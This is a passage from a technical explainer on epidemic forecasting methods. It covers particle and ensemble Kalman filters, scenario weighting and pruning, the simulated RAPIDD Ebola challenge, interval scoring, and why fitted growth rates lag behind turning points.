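3. Draw a new set of members at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, so that good members are copied and poor ones disappear.

The redraw prevents a few members from soon holding nearly all the weight. It creates identical copies, which then separate as chance affects them differently. The copies stay identical if the model contains no chance, and fixed parameters never separate, as Fearnhead and Künsch (2017) point out in *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation*. For example, copies of a member with a fixed 14-day doubling time all keep that doubling time.

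Ensemble collapse, in which one member ends up with almost all the weight, is more likely when forecasters fit many counts at once. Suppose each district's count is 5% less likely under one member than under another. With 100 districts, the counts together are only 0.6% as likely under that member. *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (2008) proves that the largest weight tends towards 1 in very large systems unless the ensemble is enormous.

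An ensemble Kalman filter keeps every member and moves it towards the count, so the weights stay equal. The size of the move depends on the gain, which is the variance of the members' predictions divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance of the count. In the three-scenario example, these variances are 0.274 and 0.09 on the logarithmic scale, so the gain is 0.75. On that scale, the average prediction moves three-quarters of the way from 459 to 200, to about 246.

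The filter also adjusts unobserved quantities, using their correlation with the predictions. Members with faster growth predicted higher counts, so the filter lowers the growth rates too. In the ensemble adjustment Kalman filter, the doubling times go from 7, 10 and 14 days to about 12, 17 and 22. The range now includes the observed 21 days, which weighting could not achieve. However, the filter assumes that the predictions follow a bell curve and that quantities are related linearly. When those assumptions fail, adding members does not guarantee that it approaches the right answer, as a particle filter would.

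Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014), in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, used this kind of filter with 300 members for Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Each member was a simulated epidemic with its own R0, incubation period, infectious period and other parameters. Initial values of average R0 ranged from 0.5 to 8. Each week they compared the members with WHO's reported cases and deaths, adjusted all the variables and parameters, and ran the members six weeks ahead. They used cumulative counts because these gave smoother estimates, although that smoothness can make estimates seem more precise than they are.

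Shaman and colleagues also had to prevent filter divergence, which happens when the scenarios become so similar that new counts barely change them. If the variance of the predictions in the three-scenario example had been 0.01, the gain would have been 0.1 and the average would have moved only a tenth of the way toward the new count. To prevent this, they artificially widened the spread of the scenarios after each update, a technique called inflation.

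The forecasts made on each date covered three scenarios. In the "no change" scenario, R0 varied randomly within its estimated range. It stayed at the bottom of that range in the "improved" scenario and at the top in the "degraded" scenario. The table shows the errors in the cumulative cases forecast on 17 August for 28 September.

| Country | Improved | No change | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | −43% | +1% | +1,253% |
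| Liberia | +27% | +109% | +430% |
| Sierra Leone | −21% | +28% | +406% |

Guinea's 1% error was partly luck, since the "no change" forecast made two weeks later was 281% too high for the same date. In Liberia, the filter's weekly adjustments did not remove the bias, and the "no change" forecasts were too high in all 21 comparisons with later counts. By 28 September, even the "improved" forecasts from all six origins were too high, so the count was below every scenario's average prediction.

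Forecasts made with a filter usually assume that current conditions will continue, so their intervals don't account for structural changes in transmission. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) states this limitation of its own forecasts.

A method that tracks past counts more closely can still forecast less accurately. Yang, Karspeck and Shaman (2014), in *Comparison of Filtering Methods for the Modeling and Retrospective Forecasting*, tested three particle-based filters and three ensemble filters on seven influenza seasons in 115 US cities. The ensemble filters generally tracked the counts better. But when the predicted peak was one to four weeks away, the particle-based filters were right to within a week 57% of the time, against 49% for the ensemble filters.

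### When no member fits

The most direct remedy is a wider prior. If the three-scenario forecaster had included growth rates from −0.05 to 0.10 a day, some members would have been close to the observed rate. A wider prior requires more computation, however, and makes projections wider at the start, when decision-makers most want precision.

The forecaster can also add scenarios later. A new scenario with a 21-day doubling time would get a weight of 0.64, the weight of the 14-day scenario would fall to 0.33, and the effective sample size would rise to 1.9 out of 4. But 0.64 is too high, because the forecaster has used the same count to choose the new scenario and to weight it. The forecaster can reduce this problem by adding several slower scenarios, including one in which cases stop growing, and weighting them on later counts.

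Filters need a steady supply of new members. Forecasters can randomly change the parameters after resampling, but changes applied to every member have to be small, so the ensemble stays near where it was. Yang and Shaman (2014), in *A simple modification for improving inference of non-linear dynamical systems*, instead made large changes to a few members. After each weekly update, they reset the share of people susceptible to influenza to between 50% and 60% in a randomly chosen 2% of members. In the particle filters, most of these outliers disappeared at the next update. But if a new strain took over, the outliers could be the only members close to the counts, and the filter would make more copies of them.

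In 4,740 runs of each of six filters, this change reduced the error in reproducing past influenza seasons 75% to 95% of the time. It also improved forecasts of the peak overall, though one filter did worse very early in the season and in some weeks just before the peak. The researchers had not yet tried the method in real time or on a pandemic.

The last remedy is to add a term for model error, which allows for every member being somewhat wrong. If the three-scenario forecaster adds a model error of 0.5 to the counting error of 0.3, the total is 0.58, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The weights become 0.04, 0.32 and 0.63, and the effective sample size rises to about 2. The 95% interval for the 14-day scenario's prediction of 283 widens to between 90 and 887.

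Shaman and colleagues built a similar allowance into transmission by letting R0 vary at random around its average. Without it, their model could not produce case counts as erratic as the real ones. But in tests on artificial data, the filter could barely estimate the size of this variation, and the estimate stayed near the middle of its starting range. Forecasters therefore often have to choose the size of the model error by judgement, and a large enough value can make almost any scenario look acceptable.

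### Pruning on bad counts

Forecasters can also drop scenarios too soon. Suppose half the cases in the three-scenario example had not yet reached the database on day 21, and the count is later corrected from 200 to 400. The weight of the 10-day scenario then rises from 0.07 to 0.63, the highest of the three. A forecaster who kept the scenario at a low weight can raise it, but one who deleted it has to notice the mistake and rebuild the scenario.

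Understating the error causes the same trouble. With a typical error of 0.15 instead of 0.3, the original count of 200 would have left the 10-day scenario with a weight of about 1 in 28,000 instead of 7%. Multiplying likelihoods from successive weeks also assumes that their errors are independent. The first count favoured the 14-day scenario over the 10-day one by 13 to 1, and three equally strong results would multiply to about 2,200 to 1. If a single laboratory backlog depressed all three counts, the combined evidence would be much closer to 13 to 1.

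Some changes in counts have little to do with transmission. Yang and colleagues note that their influenza measure, which relied partly on web searches, could jump because of media coverage. In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, a forecaster who chose scenarios based on suspected cases would have dropped every scenario with a growing epidemic in the week when officials reclassified hundreds of patients.

Forecasters can guard against this by waiting for counts to settle or by nowcasting them and including the nowcast's uncertainty in the error. They can also give each member a minimum weight, say 1%, until it has missed several complete counts.

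### Parameters and policies

Counts can help a forecaster estimate an uncertain fact, such as R0 or the number of people already infected, but they cannot determine whether a government will close schools next month. A low weight for a school-closure scenario would mean only that schools have been open so far.

The Victorian team used the Kappa counts to select 1,000 simulated outbreaks and then ran each policy option on them, from continuing the lockdown after two weeks to lifting all restrictions except masks and working from home. They therefore tested every option on the same mixture of lucky and unlucky outbreaks. In a similar analysis of Victoria's 2020 wave, the team found that easing restrictions on 28 September instead of 14 September could more than halve the risk of a resurgence. Scott and colleagues add that modellers may be fairly sure which policy is better even if they are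 very unsure how many cases will occur.

Some quantities, such as the rate of patient isolation, are partly facts to be established and partly the result of choices. In June 2026, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) applied four levels of patient isolation to sets of 500 simulations of the Ebola outbreak, which it had selected by death toll. A CDC official said the actual isolation rate was unknown but probably at the lower end of those levels, Newsday reported. Better records could establish the current rate, but the rate in August would depend on money, staff and whether patients came forward.

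### Different assumptions, same counts

A scenario can match the counts even if its assumptions are wrong. Suppose isolated patients infect nobody. If R0 is 3.0 and health workers isolate 60% of patients, each case infects 1.2 others on average (3.0 × 0.4). If R0 is 1.5 and they isolate 20%, each case also infects 1.2 others (1.5 × 0.8). Starting from 100 cases, both epidemics reach about 299 cases per generation after six generations. Matching the counts therefore supports the value of 1.2 but doesn't show which pair of assumptions is right.

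| | R0 of 3.0, 60% isolated | R0 of 1.5, 20% isolated |
|---|---|---|
| R now | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| R if isolation rises by 10 percentage points | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| R if isolation stops | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Cases per generation three generations after isolation stops, from 100 | 2,700 | 338 |

Increasing isolation by ten percentage points would end the first epidemic but not the second, and a collapse in isolation would be far worse in the first. A government could therefore make the wrong decision even with a model that fits the data perfectly.

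Other quantities offset each other in the same way. Shaman and colleagues estimated an average R0 of 0.99 and an infectious period of 2.9 days for Sierra Leone, compared with 1.69 and 10 days for Liberia. Dividing R0 by the infectious period gives a daily transmission rate twice as high in Sierra Leone, which they interpreted as the most aggressive growth. That conclusion is doubtful because an epidemic with an R0 just below 1 won't grow on average, however quickly patients infect others. Changes in reporting can also be confused with changes in transmission. In *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation*, Temfack and Wyse (2026) fixed the reporting rate using expert knowledge because falling counts could reflect less reporting, less transmission or both.

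Data from outside the series can distinguish between the explanations. Treatment-centre records show roughly what share of patients health workers isolate, though they leave out undetected patients. Counts from before isolation began also help, because cases would have tripled each generation if R0 were 3.0 but grown by only half if it were 1.5.

### Whether to retire an unlikely scenario

Planners have good reason to keep some scenarios that the counts have made unlikely. Treatment centres take weeks to build, and having too few beds in a large epidemic can lead to more deaths than having too many in a small one. Conditions also change. Restrictions had contained Victoria's earlier outbreaks, so its record gave little support to a scenario in which lockdown failed, but in mid-2021 the Delta variant kept spreading through a lockdown. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025)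 similarly notes that models may fit well in one phase of an epidemic and poorly in the next.

The first argument for dropping scenarios is that they can cause false alarm. Some worst-case projections in 2014 greatly overestimated the final Ebola toll, according to Africanews' *Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases, CDC warns* (2026), which covered new CDC projections. People who remember the largest number may ignore the next warning if that number is never reached. CDC described its 2026 models as "a planning tool" and not a forecast, according to The Express Tribune's *US warns Ebola outbreak on scale of largest 'is possible'* (2026). But Scott and colleagues found that the public often judges scenario modelling as right or wrong, so this description may not help much.

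The second argument is that keeping an unlikely scenario can create false balance. Three curves on one chart look equally credible unless the forecaster says otherwise. In the worked example, the 7-day scenario had a weight of 0.004% after day 21, but a reader could not tell that from the curves alone.

Scenarios also stay in use because they are hard to replace. *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support* (2026) attributes this to the number of research teams and the computing power that each round of long-term projections requires. In *Ensemble2*, Bay, St-Onge and colleagues (2024) pooled several scenarios into a single ensemble. They suggested that it might be improved by weighting the scenarios and letting the pool change over time. A related approach is to weight models by their recent scores.

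Much of the disagreement goes away if forecasters separate what a scenario implies about the past from what it projects for the future. The 7-day scenario implied 800 cases a week by day 21. If the count of 200 is complete, the scenario was wrong about the past, and the forecaster should drop that version. Cases could still start doubling every seven days, for instance if isolation broke down. A worst case that starts from 200 on day 21 reaches 1,600 cases a week on day 42, compared with 6,400 in the old version. The forecaster can publish the new version along with the event that would cause it, so that planners can watch for that event.

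## Tests on simulated epidemics where the truth is known

Researchers can seldom tell why a forecast of a real outbreak missed. When they simulate an outbreak, they set the transmission rate, the control measures and the reporting noise, so they can check each possible cause of error separately. They can compare a team's estimate of R with the value they chose. They can also fit the model that generated the data to those data. Because that model has the right form, any remaining error comes from chance, noisy counts and imperfect fitting.

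### The RAPIDD Ebola challenge

*Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* explains that most forecasting competitions cover seasonal diseases such as influenza because it is hard to set one up during an unexpected outbreak. By mid-2015 Ebola had ended in most of West Africa, and researchers organised a competition on simulated Ebola outbreaks instead. The US research programme RAPIDD led the competition, and Viboud, Sun and colleagues (2018) report the results in *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge*. Sixteen academic groups and US agencies formed eight teams, which submitted forecasts from September to December 2015.

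The simulator represented individual households in Liberia, and researchers had fitted it to real Ebola counts. The organisers used it to generate four outbreaks, each with an initial R of 1.5 to 1.6. All four included safe burials, treatment units and people who became more careful as the disease spread.

| Outbreak | Course | What the teams received |
|---|---|---|
| Data-rich | Controlled | Weekly counts with little noise and records of individual patients |
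| Intermediate | Controlled | Counts of middling quality |
| Data-poor | Controlled | Sparse, noisier counts |
| Uncontrolled | Control measures too weak to end it within the simulation | Sparse, noisier counts and poor information about control measures |

Teams made forecasts at five dates in each outbreak, typically two during growth, one near the peak and two during the decline. They forecast weekly cases one to four weeks ahead, the size and timing of the peak and the final number of cases. They also gave an interquartile range, which should contain the outcome half the time. They knew that control measures would come, but not which ones or when.

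Four teams used simple growth or renewal equations. A renewal equation predicts new cases from recent ones, weighted by how long people usually take to infect others. Three teams modelled transmission in more detail, and one alternated between the two approaches. The models had between two and 27 parameters.

### How large the errors were

The table shows the average percentage error in weekly cases, pooled over the four horizons and five dates. The Bayesian average, which the organisers added after the competition, weights each model by its earlier accuracy. The baseline is a standard statistical extrapolation from the last three counts.

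| | Data-rich | Intermediate | Data-poor | Uncontrolled | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median single model | 24% | 48% | 63% | 24% | 40% |
| Best single model | 10% | 27% | 36% | 15% | 30% |
| Simple average of models | 13% | 39% | 51% | 16% | 30% |
| Bayesian average | 9% | 40% | 46% | 13% | 27% |
| Baseline | 31% | 37% | 124% | 35% | 57% |

The Bayesian average outperformed the individual models in the pooled results. Viboud and colleagues write that it always did, but in the intermediate and data-poor outbreaks the best single model had clearly smaller errors. In the intermediate outbreak, the baseline also narrowly beat both averages. The case for an ensemble is that nobody knew beforehand which model would do best, and the worst one was off by 83% overall.

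When a separate group fitted the simulator to noisy counts that the simulator had produced, the error still averaged 24%, only three percentage points below the Bayesian average's error. So most of the ensemble's error probably came from noise, chance and fitting, and little from models of the wrong form. The comparison is loose because the group knew the simulator's geographical structure, which the teams did not, but did not use the field reports that the teams received.

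The number of parameters did not predict accuracy. The best short-term forecasts came from models with few parameters, fitted to a short, recent part of the outbreak. The least accurate model also had few parameters. It was a two-parameter logistic curve fitted to the counts from the first week onwards. That team's paper, *Using phenomenological models for forecasting the 2015 Ebola challenge* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2018), includes a comparison made after the competition. According to Viboud and colleagues, adding one parameter that allowed slower-than-exponential growth improved the predictions significantly. *Two approaches to forecast Ebola synthetic epidemics* (Champredon, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes one team's two entries, a compartmental model and a renewal equation, neither of which was consistently better.

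Forecasts of the final size depended far more on the date. They were wrong by 260% to 800% at the first date, but within 10% to 20% at the second, just before the peak. Policy makers had told the organisers that the final size was among the things they most wanted to know early in an outbreak.

The teams were also overconfident. Their interquartile ranges contained the true weekly count 39% of the time on average, not the expected 50%. Two teams gave ranges with a width of only about a tenth of the forecast value.

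### When transmission changed

The Imperial College London team, which had one of the most accurate models, described its method and where its forecasts missed in *A simple approach to measure transmissibility and forecast incidence* (Nouvellet, Cori and colleagues, 2018). The team estimated R from the last two, three or four weeks of counts and assumed that R would stay constant for the next four weeks. They chose the window by judgement, using the field reports and, for the data-rich outbreak, the patient records. They made 20 weekly forecasts for each outbreak, so about 10 outcomes should have fallen inside the interquartile range and 19 inside the 95% interval.

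| Outbreak | Inside interquartile range | Same, with the best window chosen afterwards | Inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-rich | 11 | 16 | 20 |
| Intermediate | 8 | 9 | 15 |
| Data-poor | 6 | 9 | 17 |
| Uncontrolled | 9 | 16 | 15 |

Even the ideal window barely helped in the intermediate and data-poor outbreaks, because transmission changed during the four weeks after the forecast and no choice of past data could correct for that. The choice of window mattered a great deal in the other two outbreaks.

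The team's judgement sometimes misled it. At the first date in the data-rich outbreak, the records showed more safe burials, so the team expected transmission to fall and chose a short window. That gave an R of 1.03, whereas the organisers had set the initial value at 1.5 to 1.6. Over four weeks, roughly two generations of Ebola, cases stay almost level at an R of 1.03 but more than double at 1.55. After the competition, the team compared its choices with an automatic rule that picked whichever window the model fitted best. The team's choices did better than the rule at 11 of the 15 dates in the three controlled outbreaks. In the uncontrolled outbreak, where the information was worst, the rule would have put 15 outcomes inside the interquartile range, compared with nine for the team's choices.

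In *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model*, Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2018) at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine also assumed no change after the last count. They used an SEIR model whose transmission rate drifts at random. They assumed a week between symptoms and reporting, and an incubation period of about six days where they had no patient records. The latest count therefore reflects infections from about 13 days earlier, and the data contain almost no evidence about transmission since then. The model's forecasts went wrong just before peaks and where cases resurged.

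Funk and colleagues also tested their county forecasts for the data-rich outbreak at longer horizons. In the first weeks, 50% to 60% of outcomes fell inside the 50% interval. At ten weeks more than 70% did, so the interval had become too wide. By then fewer than 40% of outcomes were above the median forecast, so the forecasts were too high. They think the likely cause is that R was falling overall in the simulated data while their model held transmission constant.

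The uncontrolled outbreak produced the opposite error. At the fourth date the counts appeared to turn down, mainly because of the added noise, and then growth resumed. Every model missed the renewed growth, including the simulator fitted to its own data. The Imperial team estimated R at 0.88, although Viboud and colleagues report that R stayed above 1 throughout. Most models predicted a peak that never came within the simulated period, and the median error in peak timing was eight weeks, compared with zero in the controlled outbreaks. The percentage errors in the table do not show this failure, because forecasts a few weeks ahead can be close even when the predicted direction is wrong.

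### A forecast made just before a jump

The RAPIDD organisers combined forecasts that the teams had made separately. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling*, by Temfack and Wyse, instead updates two models and their weights together as each count arrives. One is an SEIR model, and the other is a Hawkes process, in which every past case raises the expected number of new cases by an amount that fades with time. Both let transmission drift from day to day. Each model's weight depends on how well it predicted the latest count.

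The method, sequential Monte Carlo squared, uses two layers of particles. Each of the 400 outer particles holds one set of fixed parameters, such as the infectious period, and runs its own particle filter with 200 simulated epidemics.

Temfack and Wyse simulated three epidemics in a population of 50,000. They fitted both models up to day 79 and forecast the next three weeks.

- In the smooth epidemic, transmission rose and fell gradually. An SEIR model generated the data.
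- In the jump epidemic, R was about 2.1 until day 40, fell to 0.6 in a single day and stayed there until day 80. It then climbed to about 1.7 by day 93. (These values are the transmission rate multiplied by the six-day infectious period.) An SEIR model generated these data too.
- In the declining epidemic, R fell from 1.5 to 0.8 between days 30 and 55. A Hawkes process generated the data.

The table shows the typical error in daily cases, calculated so that large misses count more. The number in brackets is the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the accuracy of the whole range of a forecast. Lower is better for both.

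| Epidemic | Hawkes | SEIR | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 24.7 (8.3) | 12.0 (12.2) | 11.6 (8.2) |
| Jump | 15.0 (8.4) | 16.5 (10.2) | 15.7 (9.1) |
| Declining | 3.5 (2.0) | 3.5 (2.1) | 3.5 (2.0) |

The forecast for the jump epidemic started just as transmission began to rise, after 39 days of steady decline. Neither model could have predicted the surge, because nothing in the counts indicated it. The average of the two models scored between them because averaging adds no information about the future. Both models' 95% intervals still contained every daily count, but they were very wide. If R typically drifts by about 10% a day, as the researchers assumed, its value three weeks ahead is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5 in either direction, even if the forecaster knows today's value exactly.

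The SEIR model was slow to follow the sudden fall on day 41, and its error over the fitting period was 11.5 cases a day, against 7.1 for the Hawkes process. Few parameter sets explained the counts both before and after the fall, so the outer particles soon collapsed onto a handful of them, a problem called degeneracy. The algorithm then has to propose new values near the remaining ones and re-run the filter from day 1 to test each one. The epidemic with the sudden fall took 68 minutes of computing, compared with 28 for the smooth one.

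The true infectious period was constant in this simulation, but it is hard to separate from the transmission rate in the SEIR model, especially when transmission changes abruptly. The researchers suggest using an existing method designed for such "system shocks".

Averaging did not always give the most accurate forecast on real data. For Irish influenza, the averaged model had the lowest error over a 14-week forecast (58 cases a week, against 64 for the Hawkes process and 89 for the SEIR-type model). For three weeks of COVID-19 in late 2020, the SEIR model had a slightly lower error than the averaged model.

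### What simulations leave out

Simulated case reports are tidier than real ones. Temfack and Wyse's models assume that health workers detect every case on time and that nobody brings the infection in from elsewhere. The RAPIDD organisers deliberately included missing records, incomplete reporting and errors in the field reports, but Nouvellet and colleagues, who had worked on the real West African epidemic, found the same problems there in a more severe form. Viboud and colleagues do not mention any change in case definition like those in China in 2020, or a mass reclassification like the one in Congo in 2026. A method that does well on the RAPIDD data could still fail when officials change what they count as a case.

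A simulator can also share assumptions with the models being tested. Temfack and Wyse generated two of their epidemics with an SEIR model, and the SEIR model they tested had the same structure. They also gave it approximate starting values. For the jump epidemic, they limited the initial transmission rate to between 0.33 and 0.37, and the true value was 0.35. No forecaster would know the rate that precisely in the first weeks of a new disease.

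The RAPIDD teams knew that the data came from a published model of Ebola in Liberia, and they practised on a test dataset. Four of the eight had used similar versions of their models in the real epidemic that inspired the simulator. The organisers also built in a decline in transmission to imitate people's growing caution. Models in which growth fades therefore have an advantage in the three controlled outbreaks, so their success there is weak evidence that real epidemics will fade in the same way.

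Forecasts also have no effect on how a simulated population behaves. An alarming projection cannot prompt a lockdown or frighten people into staying at home, as one may have done in 2020.

The teams' skill and effort are hard to separate from the quality of their models. Teams could change their models between dates, and the organisers did not fully record the changes. Teams that examined the patient records and field reports did better, but that may be because they were more dedicated.

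There were also only four outbreaks, each a single run of a random process. *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations* used the same data but forecast every week, which gave 23 forecasts for the data-rich outbreak instead of five. These forecasts all come from one epidemic, so they are not independent tests. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* (2026) argues that individual epidemics provide too little evidence to rank forecasting methods reliably. It simulates many epidemics on three kinds of contact network, scores each forecast on cases 22 to 28 days ahead, and repeats the comparison on real mpox counts from London, New York, San Francisco, Madrid and Barcelona.

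Forecasters can also train an ensemble on simulated outbreaks before any real data exist. In *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting* (2026), researchers generated a large library of artificial outbreaks and used it to learn which models forecast best for outbreaks with particular features. They then weighted the models accordingly to forecast real diseases. For several diseases, this ensemble was more accurate and more stable than one with equal weights. The approach relies on the library containing outbreaks that resemble the new one.

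## Scored real-time forecasts and the problem of lag

Nobody knows the true R in a real outbreak, so forecasters can judge a real-time forecast only by the counts that follow it. To do that fairly, they have to finalize the forecast and choose the scoring method before those counts are known. Scored forecasts for COVID-19 and Ebola have repeatedly lagged behind changes in growth, so they tend to be too low as a wave builds and too high as it fades.

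### How to score a forecast

In a rolling-origin test, the forecaster picks a past date (the origin), fits the model to the data available then, forecasts the next few weeks and stores the result. They then move the origin forward, usually by a week, and repeat. Hossain and Alam (2026), in *Fractional-Order Hybrid SIR Forecasting of COVID-19 in Bangladesh and the United States*, used 25 weekly origins in 2020 and 27 in 2021. They chose a model setting using the 2020 origins and tested it on the 2021 ones, because testing a setting on the same weeks used to choose it overstates its accuracy.

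Later information can easily leak into such a test. Officials may have corrected the counts since the forecast origin, and a seven-day average centred on the origin includes three days that had not yet happened. Hossain and Alam avoided the second problem by averaging only the latest seven days.

A 20% error means little on its own because some weeks are easy to forecast. Forecasters therefore compare each model with a naive baseline, usually one that predicts that future counts will equal the latest week's. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams, used this baseline and based its prediction intervals on the baseline's past errors. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* also used this rule, among other baselines. To check whether the ranking depended on the data source, the study scored the forecasts against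 a second set of case counts as well and got broadly the same results.

Coverage, the share of outcomes inside a stated interval, should be near 95% for 95% intervals. But forecasters can achieve that by publishing very wide intervals, so they also need a score that penalises width. The weighted interval score (WIS) does this. Each interval's score is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is the distance to the nearest end multiplied by 2/α, where α is the probability that the interval leaves out. That makes the multiplier 4 for a 50% interval and 40 for a 95% interval. If a forecast has K intervals, then

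WIS = [½ × (distance from median to outcome) + sum of (α/2 × interval score)] ÷ (K + ½).

Suppose two forecasters both expect 300 cases but give different intervals.

| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% interval | 250–360 | 200–450 |
| 95% interval | 180–500 | 100–900 |
| WIS if 320 cases occur | 18 | 37 |
| WIS if 600 cases occur | 210 | 153 |

If 600 cases occur, the narrow 50% interval scores 110 + 4 × 240 = 1,070, and the narrow 95% interval scores 320 + 40 × 100 = 4,320. Multiplying these by 0.25 and 0.025 gives 267.5 and 108. The median adds half of 300, or 150. The total is 525.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives 210. The narrow forecast scores better than the wide one when the count barely changes, but worse when it jumps.

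The weighted interval score (WIS) is measured in cases, so it rises when case numbers rise. A model that submitted forecasts only in quiet months would look misleadingly good. Hub organisers therefore divide each model's score by the baseline's, or by another model's on the dates both covered. A relative WIS below 1 means the model scored better than the one it was compared with. Scenario projections need a different test because their assumptions may not have come true.

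### Why a fitted growth rate trails the epidemic

Suppose cases grow at rate r₁ until the rate changes to r₂. A forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms of the counts in a trailing window, and a share f of that window falls after the change.

If the window has length 1, the logged count is r₁t plus (r₂ − r₁) times an extra term that is zero until the change and then rises one for one with time. The slope of the fitted line is the covariance of the logged count with time, divided by the variance of time. The covariance of the extra term with time is f²/4 − f³/6, and the variance of time is 1/12. The slope is therefore r₁ + (r₂ − r₁)(3f² − 2f³), so the new rate has a weight of 3f² − 2f³.

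The table applies this to a 28-day window in which growth falls from 8% to 3% a day. The last two columns show how many times too high a four-week projection would be. One column's projection starts from the true current count, so only the growth rate is wrong, and the other's starts from the end of the fitted line.

| Days since the change | Weight on the new rate | Estimated growth per day | Four-week error, rate alone | Four-week error, from the fitted line |
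|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16% | 7.2% | 3.3 times | 4.0 times |
| 14 | 50% | 5.5% | 2.0 times | 2.4 times |
| 21 | 84% | 3.8% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 28 | 100% | 3.0% | none | none |

The last column is worse because a straight line cannot fit the bend. A week after the change, the line ends about 22% above the current count. Forecasters can avoid that part of the error by starting from a recent average of complete counts.

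If growth rises from 3% to 8% instead, the projections are too low. A week after the change, the four-week projection is less than a third of the true figure.

Under the same formula, the middle two weeks of a 28-day window get 69% of the weight and the newest week gets 16%. If the growth rate changes steadily, the fitted rate equals the true rate half a window ago, so a 28-day window lags by 14 days and a 14-day window by seven. The shorter window gives a noisier estimate. Fitting with a Poisson distribution shortens the lag somewhat while cases are growing, because larger counts get more weight and the newest counts are the largest. It lengthens the lag while cases are declining.

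### Recognising lag

In the invented wave below, a growth forecaster multiplies the latest count by the latest weekly growth factor, while the baseline repeats the latest count. Weeks 1 and 2 had 100 and 150 cases.

| Week | Reported | Growth forecast | Error | Baseline | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 225 | 225 | 0 | 150 | −75 |
| 4 | 300 | 338 | +38 | 225 | −75 |
| 5 | 330 | 400 | +70 | 300 | −30 |
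| 6 | 300 | 363 | +63 | 330 | +30 |
| 7 | 225 | 273 | +48 | 300 | +75 |
| 8 | 150 | 169 | +19 | 225 | +75 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 150 | +50 |

The growth forecast is too high five weeks running. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, five in a row on the high side would happen about once in 32 tries. That calculation needs independent errors, so it works best with one-week forecasts. Four-week forecasts from successive weeks share three of their four weeks, and a single surprise can push several of them the same way. (The errors in the 2026 Congo analysis were one-sided too.)

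Whether the growth forecast is more accurate than the baseline depends on the phase of the wave. Over all seven weeks, the growth forecast has an average error of 34 cases and the baseline has 59. But in weeks 5 and 6, around the peak, the growth forecast misses by about 67 cases and the baseline by 30. An average over the whole wave would hide this failure around the peak, when hospitals most need to know whether to add beds.

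Forecasters can also shift the forecasts in time and find the shift that gives the smallest error. Moving the baseline forecasts one week earlier makes them match the reports exactly. Shifting the growth forecast does not help, because its highest value, 400, already falls in the same week as the real peak. If growth declines steadily and the forecaster starts from the latest count, the forecasts for a given horizon trace the true curve multiplied by a constant. With growth falling by 0.2 percentage points a day and a 28-day window, they are 1.3 times the true values one week ahead, 1.8 times at two weeks and 4.8 times at four. The delay is in the growth rates, so those are the series to align. In the invented wave, the forecaster's weekly growth factors match the true ones from a week earlier.

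The remaining checks split scores and coverage into rise, peak and fall. Splitting by the phase at the forecast origin avoids an error that even an ideal forecaster would show if weeks were sorted by what happened later. If that forecaster gives a rise and a fall equal chances, the median forecast lies between them, so it is too low whenever a rise follows.

Hossain and Alam compared one-week forecasts for Bangladesh in 2021 from an ordinary model and from a version in which earlier infections influence the present for longer. On the 10 forecast dates when the epidemic was growing, both were about 2% too high on average. On the 17 dates when it was shrinking, the longer-memory version was 5.6% too high and the ordinary one 2.9%. They suggest that infections from the previous wave kept raising the longer-memory forecasts, but say that the comparison does not prove it.

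### Model lag or reporting delay

Forecasts can lag behind an epidemic because the model adapts slowly or because data arrive late. Incomplete recent counts lower the fitted growth rate in every phase, whereas a slow model makes forecasts too low when growth speeds up and too high when it slows.

The errors from lag and missing recent cases can partly cancel. If growth fell from 8% to 3% a week ago and the last three days are missing 20%, 40% and 60% of their cases, the 28-day window gives an estimate of about 6% instead of 7.2%. This is closer to the true rate, but only because cases are missing. Nowcasting those cases would then make the forecast worse. The forecaster should still nowcast them and correct the lag separately.

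Testing directly how much forecast error comes from incomplete reporting requires a saved copy of the counts as they stood on each date. The forecaster runs the same model from the same date twice, once with the counts available then and once with the final counts for the same days. Any error that disappears in the second run came from incomplete reporting, and the rest came from the model or from a later change in the epidemic. Comparing forecasts made just before the change with forecasts made two or three weeks after it helps separate those two causes, since no model could have followed a change that had not happened.

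Counts by date of report need another check, because each case enters them late even if officials never revise them. A constant delay shifts the whole curve without changing its growth rate, so the two runs would agree and both would be late. Comparing the reports with cases by date of test or illness shows the size of the delay. Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, note that most US states reported cases a day or two after the test. A delay that short explains little of a two-week lag.

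In *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (2019), Funk, Camacho and colleagues scored their forecasts of Ebola in Sierra Leone's Western Area. The cleaned patient database updated slowly, so its counts for the latest weeks were too low. They instead used daily situation reports for the weeks since the database had last caught up. Their forecasts were still too high on average. Missing cases would have made them too low, so the error points to the model.

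### US case forecasts at turning points

The US hub provides the largest body of scored forecasts. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, scored about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from July 2020 to December 2021, one to four weeks ahead, for the nation, states and counties. Seven of 22 sets of forecasts beat the baseline for states, and 11 did for the nation. The hub's ensemble, which took the median across models, beat the baseline at every scale.

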